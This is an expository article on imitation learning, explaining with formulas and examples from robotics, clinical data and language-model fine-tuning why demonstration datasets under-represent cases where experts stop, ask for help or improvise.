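# Learning from demonstrations that rarely include the hard or off-nominal cases

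## Imitation learning and the meaning of deferral

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine on records of experts at work. Training adjusts the machine until it acts much as the expert did in similar situations, without anyone writing rules for the task or scoring the machine's attempts. Engineers use the approach for robot arms and self-driving cars, medical researchers have tried it on hospital records, and it is a standard step in turning a language model into a useful assistant. It works best when the records contain many examples of similar situations. But most records of expert work show routine cases, and they tend to include few or no examples of an expert improvising, stopping or calling a colleague.

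Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket from several hundred demonstrations, all of which began with the bottle on the table and ended with it in the basket. The robot is then switched on in front of an empty table. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this test, run in simulation on a type of robot controller that succeeds more than 90% of the time under the usual conditions. When the researchers removed the bottle but kept the instruction the same, the arm still made its grasping motion towards the spot where the bottle normally stands. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These observations were qualitative, so they show that the behaviour happens but not how often.

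Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration for such a robot begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines also cut out the steps in which the arm does not move. The training data therefore contain no example in which holding still was the right thing to do. The people who recorded the demonstrations would have known what to do about a missing bottle, but no demonstration shows them doing it.

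### Demonstrations, policies and the loss

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations, or "states", and the actions an expert took in them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, where each $s$ is a state and each $a$ is an action. For a robot, $s$ might be a camera image plus the joint angles, and $a$ might be a small movement of the hand. The expert is usually a person steering the robot by remote control, but it can also be a scripted program.

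A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps a situation to an action. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ means the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. Jang and colleagues studied robots that run vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to movements.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. It cuts all the demonstrations up into $M$ separate pairs of situation and action, and treats each pair as a question with its answer. Training then looks for the $\theta$ that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

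$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the situation in pair $j$ and $a_j$ is the expert's action in it, so $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$ is the probability that the policy currently gives to that action. The negative logarithm of this probability is a penalty that is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. The formula averages this penalty over all $M$ pairs.

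The goal is to find the policy under which the expert's recorded choices, taken together, are most probable. If the pairs are independent, this joint probability is a product of $M$ numbers, and taking its logarithm gives a sum that is easier to work with and has its maximum in the same place. Santana points out that the independence assumption ignores how each moment of a demonstration leads to the next. For continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the usual loss is the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's. This is the same loss up to constants if the policy's output is treated as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), uses the task and the recent history where the formula above uses only $s$.

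The loss sums only over the $M$ recorded pairs. Two policies can agree on all of these pairs but differ when the table is empty, a case missing from the recordings, with one reaching across the table while the other waits. Their losses are identical, so minimising the loss does not favour either policy. The trained policy's behaviour at an empty table therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise.

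A policy that chooses from a list of actions always picks one, because its probabilities over the list sum to 1 whatever the input. It can choose "none of these" only if somebody put that option on the list, and some systems deliberately leave it off. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that pushes objects through clutter with "no learned stop action". It stops when it reaches a limit on steps and travel set outside the policy. The robot succeeded in 90% of its hardware trials, so the design is reasonable for a bounded task, but limiting how long the robot pushes does not enable it to recognise when it should not be pushing.

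### The same loss in language models and clinics

Supervised fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on example prompts with expert responses. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this outright as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations, and the match is exact. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) spells it out for a prompt $x$ and an expert solution made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_T$:

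$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The situation is the prompt plus what the expert has written so far, and the action is the next token. The loss is the same as the robot's, apart from a constant factor. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the loss applies only to the response tokens, so the model is not trained to produce the prompt.

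The same limit applies to language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training them, says that the model copies the expert's path and does not learn "what to do when the situation does not match any example". *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model learning to book flights on the web. If all its demonstrations are successful bookings, it has never seen the error message that follows an invalid date. One important difference from robotics is that, before fine-tuning, a language model has already trained on a great deal of general text, including many examples of people admitting ignorance, so it can already produce the phrase "I don't know". Fine-tuning may still not teach it which questions call for that answer.

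Hospitals routinely record patients' conditions and how clinicians respond, so a clinician's charted orders can serve as demonstrations. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) flattens patients' records into pairs as described above, with the patient's condition as the input and the clinician's treatment as the label. Its policy is a nearest-neighbour rule, which estimates what clinicians would do from what they did for the most similar recorded patients. The rule always finds some nearest patients, however different they are from the current one. According to *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), other fields call this kind of estimation "propensity estimation" or "policy recovery", and these terms are useful for searching the medical literature.

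The chart often does not even list the actions. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) used records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The records averaged 215 hours, and the researchers described each hour by 48 values. The raw data did not mark interventions, so they inferred them from changes in four quantities. If one of these moved by more than a threshold set by physicians (25 mmHg for arterial oxygen pressure, for instance), they labeled that hour "Increase" or "Decrease". They labeled the rest "Same", which made up most of the labels.

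That label can describe several different events. A doctor may have studied the patient and decided not to intervene, or nobody may have looked. A doctor may also have acted and offset a decline, so the reading stayed flat. The label does not distinguish these cases, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn when clinicians deliberately hold back.

"Expert" here means whoever produced the record. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) illustrates this with statins, which lower cholesterol. A policy that imitates a medical community will prescribe statins when that community does, but it will not learn how to treat a disease that the community does not know how to treat.

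### Off-nominal cases, coverage and deferral

Engineers use "off-nominal" for departures from normal operation. NASA's software guidance applies the term to a system's behaviour, which it traces to unpredicted sequences of events, out-of-range values, and hardware or network problems. For imitation learning, the term is more useful when applied to circumstances. An off-nominal case is then a situation outside the routine for which a procedure or habit was made, such as the empty table.

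Off-nominal cases can be planned for. Airlines have written procedures for emergencies, but Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, report that crews practise them twice a year or less and rarely use them. Rare cases can also be important. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most decisions in treating patients at risk of shock occur in stable, routine states where any reasonable action leads to much the same outcome, but in a minority the choice of treatment is pivotal. The behaviour cloning loss is a plain average over decisions, so the routine ones dominate it.

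Coverage is the set of situations that the demonstrations represent well enough to learn from. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that if a context can come up in use but never appears in the expert data, the data cannot identify what the expert would do in it. Otherwise, coverage is a matter of degree and depends on the learner. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object away from its usual place, two policies dropped to zero success beyond a shift of 0.2 units, while a larger one with more varied training data kept some success up to about 0.4. The number of demonstrations is a poor guide to coverage, because the five-hundredth recording of the same bottle on the same table adds very little. Gao and colleagues therefore separate diversity of objects and surroundings from repetition under the same conditions.

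Deferral is any choice not to carry on alone. Its form varies by field, and so does the output a learner would need to produce to defer.

| Field | Forms of deferral | What the learner would have to output |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Holding still, stopping part-way, asking a person, handing over control | A command of zero movement, or a separate signal to stop or call |
| Clinical care | Consulting a colleague, handing over the case, withholding a treatment, withdrawing one already under way | "No change", an order to discontinue, or no recommendation at all |
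| Language models | Saying "I don't know", asking a question back, declining, referring the user to a person | Ordinary words |

When a question-answering model declines to give a definite answer, this is usually called abstention. For robots, Jang and colleagues define an exact measure of holding still called a non-start, in which the arm completes no task, touches nothing and stays within 5 cm of where it began. They chose 5 cm because an arm that is holding still moves a few millimetres at most, while an arm on its way to an object travels tens of centimetres. Avoiding contact alone would be too weak a test, since an arm can move around without touching anything.

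Withholding and withdrawing treatment fit the definition less neatly than the rest, because a doctor who withdraws treatment is often sure of the decision. Both belong on the list because they are choices not to proceed, and because a record full of treatments given can under-represent them in the same way.

Deferral also differs from intervention, because the learner decides when to defer, while an expert decides when to take over from a running policy. Deferral can prevent useful work, since a robot that never moves will never grasp at empty air but will never fill a basket either. Over-deferral means stopping, asking or abstaining when the learner would have done well alone. Any measure of deferral that leaves this out will give a good score to a robot that never moves.

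### Drift and gaps in the record

A cloned policy can encounter unfamiliar situations in two ways. Researchers often call both "covariate shift", meaning that the situations in training differ from those in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to deploying cloned policies that people can trust.

A learner can drift into situations missing from its demonstrations through its own small errors. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. When the car brakes once by mistake on the road, it treats its own braking as a cue to brake again and moves steadily further from anything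 the human driver did. Such errors accumulate because each makes the next more likely.

The other way is a gap in the record, where the learner meets a case that experts also met but the data do not show. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, formally separate this gap from drift. Here $d_E$ is how often the expert is in each state, $d_\pi$ is how often the learner is, and $d_D$ is how often each state appears in the data. Drift means that $d_\pi$ differs from $d_E$, while a gap means that $d_D$ does, even though every recorded action is a true expert action. In their example, recording devices run at different rates in different rooms of a building, so the data under-represent some of the rooms the expert walked through.

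We can usually tell them apart by asking whether the situation would still have come up with the expert at the controls. The human driver would not be stuck braking for no reason, but the person controlling the robot would face the same empty table at the first step, before the policy could have made an error.

The two problems need different remedies. Imitating the recorded actions more closely reduces drift, since there are fewer errors to start it, but does nothing for the empty table. Seo and colleagues give some recorded pairs more weight than others, which can help when a kind of situation is scarce in the data. But where $d_D$ is zero, there are no recorded pairs to weight.

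In practice, the two can occur in the same event. Suppose the learner drops the bottle, which is an instance of drift. The experts sometimes dropped it too and picked it up again, but whoever assembled the data deleted those runs and kept only the clean ones. The learner therefore lacks the examples it needs of recovery, meaning actions that bring a task from a failed or unusual state back to a familiar one. Even a complete record would not help in situations that no expert has ever met.

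### Improvising and stopping

The expert's response to the off-nominal case also matters. When the table is empty, one operator might steer the arm to a shelf, find the bottle there and carry on. Another might let go of the controls and call a supervisor. Both responses could be right, but a learner would get very different data from them.

The operator who improvised took an unusual action. If anyone kept the recording, it contains ordinary pairs of situation and action, in a form that behaviour cloning can use. The loss penalises the policy for giving the trip to the shelf a low probability, as it would for any other recorded action. There may be too few such pairs to learn from, and they may not show what prompted the detour.

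The operator who stopped and called the supervisor took no task action, and the robot's data have no place for the call because it isn't a movement of the arm. The data show only a recording that breaks off, or a period of stillness that a pipeline may trim. In the ECMO data, a considered decision to wait is recorded as just another "Same". When an expert reads a question for a fine-tuning set and leaves it blank, there are no response tokens, so the decision adds no term to the loss.

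Imitation learning can teach a policy to stop only if someone includes stopping as an action in the training data. For one of their policies, Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction in about 15% of training samples with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the target to zero arm movement. The researchers added these targets themselves, without expert demonstrations, and chose which situations called for them.

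## How hard cases drop out of demonstration data

Cases where experts stop, improvise or call for help can drop out at every step between the work and the training set. Some are so rare that few recordings contain them, and some are never recorded. People who build datasets remove others on purpose, usually for good reasons.

### Rare cases in a complete record

Hard cases would be rare in demonstration data even if nobody removed any. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, a self-driving car company, for difficult situations such as furniture on the road or another vehicle cutting in. Automatic rules and a model that interprets images flagged 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which left roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the log. The share depends on what the rules count as difficult, and the search would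 miss an odd event that no rule describes. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, routine driving would still make up more than 99% of the log.

Most demonstration datasets contain only what someone chose to keep. A driving log is an exception because it runs continuously, so when a driver stops for a sofa in the road, the log includes the stop.

### How selection changes the deferral rate

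Let $\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s)$ be the probability that the expert defers in situation $s$. Suppose that each deferral has a chance $k_d$ of ending up in the training data and each completion has a chance $k_c$. Out of all the times the expert meets $s$, a fraction $\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s)\,k_d$ become deferrals in the data, and a fraction $(1-\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s))\,k_c$ become completions. The deferral rate in the data is the first of these divided by their sum:

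$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{defer} \mid s) = \frac{\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s)\,k_d}{\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s)\,k_d + (1-\pi_E(\text{defer} \mid s))\,k_c}$$

If $k_d$ and $k_c$ are equal, they cancel and the data show the expert's true rate, apart from chance variation.

Suppose an expert meets 10,000 situations, 200 of them hard. The expert defers in 120 of the hard cases and completes the other 80, a deferral rate of 60%. The dataset keeps every completion ($k_c = 1$) but only 5% of deferrals ($k_d = 0.05$). It therefore contains 80 completions and 6 deferrals from hard cases, a deferral rate of 7%. A policy that imitated these data perfectly would carry on alone in 93% of hard cases, while the expert did so in 40%. If the expert completed all 9,800 routine cases, the dataset has 9,886 entries, and a random sample of 100 would most likely contain no deferrals.

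The expert's odds of deferring in a hard case are 120 to 80, or 1.5. Selection multiplies these odds by $k_d/k_c$, here 0.05, which gives 0.075, or 6 to 80. Selection affects the deferral rate only through this ratio, so discarding half of the completions and 97.5% of the deferrals would produce the same rate. If $k_d$ is zero, the data contain no deferrals, and any situation in which the expert always defers is missing entirely.

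The 5% is an illustration. Few datasets are documented well enough to work out either chance, but the documentation for many describes practices that lower $k_d$.

### Collection scripts and success filters

Some of the selection happens before recording starts. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions recorded demonstrations on the same type of robot arm. In each new scene, the collector entered all the tasks that could be done there. For each recording, the software picked one at random and prompted the collector to perform it, which stopped people from favouring easy tasks or nearby objects. The collector then marked whether the attempt had succeeded.

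Giving collectors a list of tasks for each scene is a sensible way to get varied data, but the list is unlikely to include impossible tasks, such as fetching a bottle that isn't there. Collectors therefore rarely face a situation where the right response is to do nothing. A collector who stopped, perhaps because the task turned out to be unsafe, would presumably have to mark the attempt as unsuccessful.

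The DROID collectors recorded about 76,000 successes and 16,000 attempts that they marked "not successful". The researchers released both but counted only the successes towards the size of the dataset, and later users can easily drop the rest. The version of DROID used for a more recent robot policy, *MolmoAct2* (2026), has 74,604 recordings, all successful, each with at least one instruction and no significant pauses.

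*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA policy, used a stricter test on demonstrations of simulated tasks. It replayed each recording in the simulator and dropped it if the replay did not complete the task. This removed 307 of 2,000 demonstrations, including 46 of 500 in one group of tasks and 121 of 500 in the group of long tasks, where more can go wrong. Some of the original attempts may have succeeded even though the replay failed, so these numbers are not a count of operators' mistakes.

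A success filter keeps a run in which the operator drops the bottle, picks it up and finishes the job, but stricter filters remove it. For *Imagining Recovery* (2026), researchers collected 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing, and kept only the clean runs that passed a quality check. Every collision or displaced object in their later tests was therefore new to the policy. Recoveries are scarce even without such a check. In *RaC* (2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues found them in only 3.68% of DROID's recordings.

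*DreamVLA* (2026) trains humanoid robots on simulated runs, keeping only those that succeed. It notes that this filtering improves the quality of the data but changes their distribution, and it later adds recoveries from the learner's own failures.

### Motionless steps

Holding still is the simplest way for a robot arm to defer, but many pipelines delete it from the demonstration data. *OpenVLA* removed all "no-op" actions, which have almost no movement or rotation of the arm and no change in the gripper. Without this step, the policy learned to copy the pauses and then froze indefinitely at certain points.

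Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran into the same problem with 225 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket. Each recording began with a meaningless pause before the operator moved, typically about 2.8 seconds long, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all frames. One type of policy imitated them and hardly ever started moving until Cowling cut the pauses from its training data.

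The rules for removing pauses depend only on movement, so they can also remove deliberate waits. *SCAP* (2026) counts a step as idle if no joint turns by as much as 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than a tenth of a millimetre. It removes idle steps from the beginning, middle and end of a recording, however short the pause, and takes the next remaining step as the action to imitate. Suppose an operator waited for someone's hand to leave the workspace before reaching in. After editing, the action to imitate at the start of the wait is the reach that followed it. The policy therefore learns to reach in while the hand is still there, unless it treats the hand as a cue to behave differently, which the data give it no reason to learn.

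Pauses also carry information about difficulty. In *MoMaGen* (2025), operators working in simulation hesitated before grasping an object because they found depth hard to judge, and the researchers removed these "frozen" segments before training. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, report that pauses in successful expert recordings often come just before a difficult manoeuvre. They also warn that filtering out the pauses takes careful tuning and can make a policy less precise. Most such pauses aren't deferrals, since the operator went on to finish the task. But filtering them out removes one of the few signs of where the expert found the task hard, along with any deliberate decisions to wait.

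### Agents that solved the task

Success filtering is also standard for language model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing code and running it. The expert is usually a stronger model. It attempts many tasks, an automatic test checks each result, and only the runs that pass go into fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) reports that this practice discarded about 61% of the runs collected for SWE-smith, a dataset of programming tasks. For *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three sets of tools, and the researchers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test. That is about a quarter of the runs if the model attempted each task once with each set.

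Filtering out unsuccessful runs does improve the trained model. When Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 successful runs, it solved 30.9% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 28.5% when they added 5,000 unsuccessful runs. However, this measure counts only solved problems, so a model gets no credit whether it reports that it is stuck or submits a broken fix. The comparison therefore cannot show whether filtering made the model worse at stopping when it is stuck.

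The filter also removes good responses to hard cases. If a run counts only when the final code passes all the tests, a run in which the model stopped to ask what an ambiguous request meant, and never submitted any code, will fail however sensible the question was. $k_d$ is therefore zero for deferrals that end the run. Recoveries within a run can pass the filter, but they are uncommon. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10.0% of 34,772 runs by agents using software tools contained a decision worth imitating after a genuine error.

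A success filter can keep deferrals if the task set includes tasks for which deferring is the correct answer. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes computer-use agents that sometimes receive impossible tasks. For these tasks, the pipeline keeps the agent's reasoning and its final action, which ends the run and declares failure. It removes all the actions in between, so the data contain the decision to give up but not the actions that led to it.

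### Hand-overs and missing reasons

When an expert hands a case to someone else, the parts before and after the hand-over are often stored separately, or one of them isn't recorded. Data cleaning can also remove hand-overs. *How May I Help You?* (2017), a study of customer service conversations on Twitter, excluded every conversation with more than one agent. This was reasonable for a study that aimed to label what each message was doing. But it also excluded any conversation that one agent passed to another, so a model trained on the remaining conversations would have no examples of hand-overs between agents.

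Hospital doctors often ask a specialist for informal advice, called a "curbside" consultation, which the specialist gives without seeing the patient. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, surveyed doctors at an academic medical centre about these conversations. Of those in internal medicine, 61.6% said the advice often went into the medical record, as did 73.9% of those in infectious diseases. The figures are rough, because only 90 of 398 doctors responded and they were giving their impressions, but they suggest that many of these conversations go unrecorded.

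*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a New York case in which a patient with a headache died of an undiagnosed brain haemorrhage. The junior doctor said that a neurologist had advised against more tests. The neurologist did not remember the conversation, and nobody had written it down. In this patient's chart, a learner would find only an example of a doctor deciding against more tests without consulting anyone.

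*Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* measures something similar directly, by comparing what British GPs said with what they wrote. Safety-netting is advice about what to watch for and when to come back, so it is a conditional form of deferral. The GPs gave this advice in 192 of 295 consultations but recorded it in only 90 of those 192 (47%). They recorded 88% of medical problems, but recorded the advice for only 41% of the problems for which they gave it. Individual GPs recorded it for anywhere from none to 87% of the relevant problems.

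An improvised action is more likely to be recorded than a conversation, but the reason for it may not be. *How can patient registries facilitate guideline-based healthcare?* examines a registry of children with inflammatory bowel disease. For the period studied, the registry data show where doctors departed from guidelines but not why. A test might have been skipped because the doctor judged it unnecessary for that child or because the clinic didn't have the equipment. The data look the same in both cases, but only the first reflects a medical judgement that a learner should copy.

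Hu, Wen and colleagues describe the equivalent for software agents, in which a recorded action uses an account or order number that the data collector had but that never appeared in the conversation. The action worked, so it passes the success filter, but a policy that imitates it learns to supply numbers it has no way to obtain. The same could happen with the robot operator who finds the bottle on a shelf. If a colleague called out where it was and the robot records only images, the recording doesn't show the reason for the detour. A policy could learn from it that experts sometimes go to the shelf, but not when to go.

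### Selective labels

Sometimes the record includes the action but not its outcome. Selective labels are outcomes that are observed only when a person made a certain decision. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give bail, lending and hiring as examples. A judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether the defendant would return for trial, and a bank must make a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it.

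De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that receives more than 15,000 calls a year. The researchers could see whether a child was living away from home within two years only if a call worker had chosen to investigate the report. Let $X$ be the information about a call, $Y$ that outcome, and $D=1$ the decision to investigate. A model trained on the available outcomes estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of the outcome among investigated calls with the same information. Screening new calls requires $P(Y \mid X)$, which covers all calls.

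When experts all agree, some kinds of case have no labels at all, so giving scarce cases more weight, as Seo and colleagues do with demonstrations, does not help. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of people arrested for murder in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible for release before trial. They suggest using the experts' consistent decision as the label in such cases, which works only if the experts are right.

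Experts may also act on things that never enter the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Labeled cases can then differ from the rest even when their records look identical. Chen and colleagues recover some of the missing information by using differences between decision-makers, since a lenient judge will release some people whom a stricter one would hold. Their method requires defendants to be assigned to judges more or less at random, and it needs further assumptions to give an exact answer.

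Deferral creates the same problem, because when an expert stops, nobody finds out whether carrying on would have worked. The most serious example is a doctor who withdraws life support after predicting that a patient will not recover. In the counted example above, even if the dataset includes the expert's success rate on the 80 hard cases they completed, that rate is a poor guide to the other 120, which the expert probably left alone because they looked worse.

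### What more data would repair

More data of the same kind would help with rarity, since ten times as many miles of driving logs should contain about ten times as many difficult miles. Searching the logs for those miles takes fewer resources than training on everything. Xu and colleagues used their search to build a dataset of 4,021 difficult driving clips, each 20 seconds long.

Collecting more demonstrations would not undo the effect of a filter. If the expert in the counted example met 100,000 situations instead of 10,000, the hard cases in the data would contain 60 deferrals and 800 completions, so the deferral rate would still be 7%. The larger sample would only make the wrong rate look more certain. With selective labels, too, a model's error rate on labelled cases can remain different from its true error rate however many cases there are.

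*FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with programming tasks. A strong model made five attempts at each of 2,401 tasks and never solved 832 of them, so a success filter left no demonstrations for those tasks. Five more attempts at each of the 832 solved only 119 (14.3%). The extra demonstrations still raised the share of test problems that a smaller model solved at its first attempt from 59.6% to 63.0%. But because the filter kept only successes, it would never keep an attempt in which the strong model recognised that a task was beyond it and stopped, however many more attempts the model made.

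Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem of unrecorded reasons either, because adding patients to a registry adds more unexplained departures from the guidelines. Since 2016, the bowel disease registry has let doctors add a comment explaining a decision, which a learner can use when they fill it in.

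## What a learner can and cannot infer about deferral

### Two experts with identical data

Two operators respond differently to an empty table. Operator A searches the shelf for the bottle, while operator B stops and calls a supervisor. If they act identically whenever the bottle is on the table, and every recording begins with it there, nobody could tell from the recordings which operator was at the controls.

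The probability of a demonstration makes this precise. If the expert follows policy $\pi$, it is

$$P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T, a_T) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance of starting in $s_0$ and the last product describes how the world responds. The policy enters only through the situations that occur in the demonstration. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, all policies that match the expert in the recorded situations are equally likely given the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B after seeing the data $D$ are

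$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

so they are whatever they were before. A neural network has no explicit prior odds, but its architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure play the same role.

A better algorithm would not help. Suppose the trained policy stops at an empty table with probability $q$. It is wrong with probability $q$ if the expert was A, and $1-q$ if the expert was B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the policy is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two operators.

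Rajaraman and colleagues also work out how much reward a learner can lose because of such gaps. In one of their worst cases, a learner has $N$ demonstrations and there are many rare starting situations, each with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 100 demonstrations, the chance that none of them includes a particular rare situation is $(100/101)^{100}$, or about 37%. If there are 50 of these situations, the learner starts in one it has never seen in about 18% of runs. It then has to guess what the expert would do, and only the expert's action earns any reward. This result holds even if the learner knows exactly how the world responds to every action, because it still doesn't know which action the expert would have chosen.

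The argument applies only to learners that have nothing but the recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) construct a task in which the learner copies one of two experts. One situation would immediately reveal which expert it is, but the expert never enters that situation. No method can make use of it from recordings alone, but a learner that deliberately enters it can identify the expert after a few attempts. Similarly, a single recording of the operator in front of the empty table would distinguish A from B.

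### What training does to an unused option

Training also affects what a network does in situations it has never seen. If "defer" is a possible output but never the recorded action, training only pushes its probability down.

A network that chooses from a list usually gives each option $k$ a score $z_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(k\mid s) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

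For a pair with recorded action $a$, the behaviour cloning loss is then $-\ln\pi(a\mid s) = -z_a + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $a$ is not "defer", only the second term depends on the score for deferring, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{defer}}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{defer}}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \pi(\text{defer}\mid s)$$

When deferring is not the recorded action, the gradient of the loss with respect to the deferral score is always positive. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so every such step lowers the deferral score. The scores for other options are also lowered when those options are not the recorded action, but they are raised when they are.

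The push against deferral is 0.2 when the policy gives deferral a 20% probability and 0.01 when it gives 1%, so it shrinks as the probability falls but never changes sign. The probability of deferring can still rise briefly if a step mostly lowers the probability of another wrong option. Over many steps, it heads towards zero in the recorded situations because that minimizes the loss. If the data did contain deferrals, the average gradient would be $\pi(\text{defer}\mid s) - P_{\text{data}}(\text{defer}\mid s)$, and the policy would settle at the deferral rate in the data, such as the filtered 7% in the earlier example.

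The suppression can spread to situations that are not in the data. In the last layer of a typical network, the score is $z_{\text{defer}}(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + b$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that the earlier layers compute and $b$ is a constant. If we hold the features fixed, one training step of size $\eta$ on a recorded situation $s$ changes the score in another situation $s'$ by

$$\Delta z_{\text{defer}}(s') = -\eta\,\pi(\text{defer}\mid s)\,\bigl[\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s') + 1\bigr]$$

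The 1 comes from $b$, which is the same in every situation. In many networks the features are never negative, so the bracket is at least 1 and each step lowers the score everywhere, including at the empty table. The probability of deferring may not fall everywhere, though, because the features and the other scores change too.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide experimental evidence for this kind of spread in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs became less familiar, networks' outputs tended to move towards the best constant answer, the one that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker features, so that constants such as $b$ dominate the output. For a network trained with the loss above, the best constant answer is the share of each label in the training data, which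 is zero for an option that is never the label.

One experiment tested abstention on four sets of images. A system could name the object in an image, for a reward of 1 if correct and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. An ordinary classifier, trained on labels that never included abstaining, almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were. A second network learned to predict the reward for each option and chose the highest. It abstained more often as the images became less familiar. With ten classes, always naming the same one earns $(1 - 9\times4)/10 = -3.5$ on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

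The second network is not a counterexample to the two-experts argument, because its training data included the value of abstaining for every image, which demonstrations do not contain. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images designed to fool a network, and they did not test imitation learning.

A robot policy that outputs a movement may have no score for deferring, in which case no amount of training could make it call a supervisor. It can hold still by outputting a movement of zero, but squared loss treats zero like any other movement. The best constant output under that loss is the average recorded movement, which is zero only if the recorded movements cancel out.

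Language models are an intermediate case. The words in "I don't know" appear in many example responses, so training does not suppress them in general. But if the example responses to factual questions always begin with the answer, training makes the model less likely to begin its responses to such questions with "I don't know".

### What 1,000 demonstrations without a deferral rule out

The absence of deferrals is still evidence about the expert. If the expert defers in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no deferrals in $n$ independent demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

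$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of demonstrations gives approximately the same result. At a rate of 0.3%, a robot that handles 10,000 jobs a day would meet 30 cases a day in which the expert would have deferred.

The limit applies to the average over the situations in the sample, and it can be much higher for a particular kind of situation. If 20 of the 1,000 demonstrations were hard cases, the same formula with $n = 20$ gives a limit of 14%, so the expert might defer in up to one hard case in seven. If no demonstration began with an empty table, then $n = 0$ for empty tables, and the expert might always defer there.

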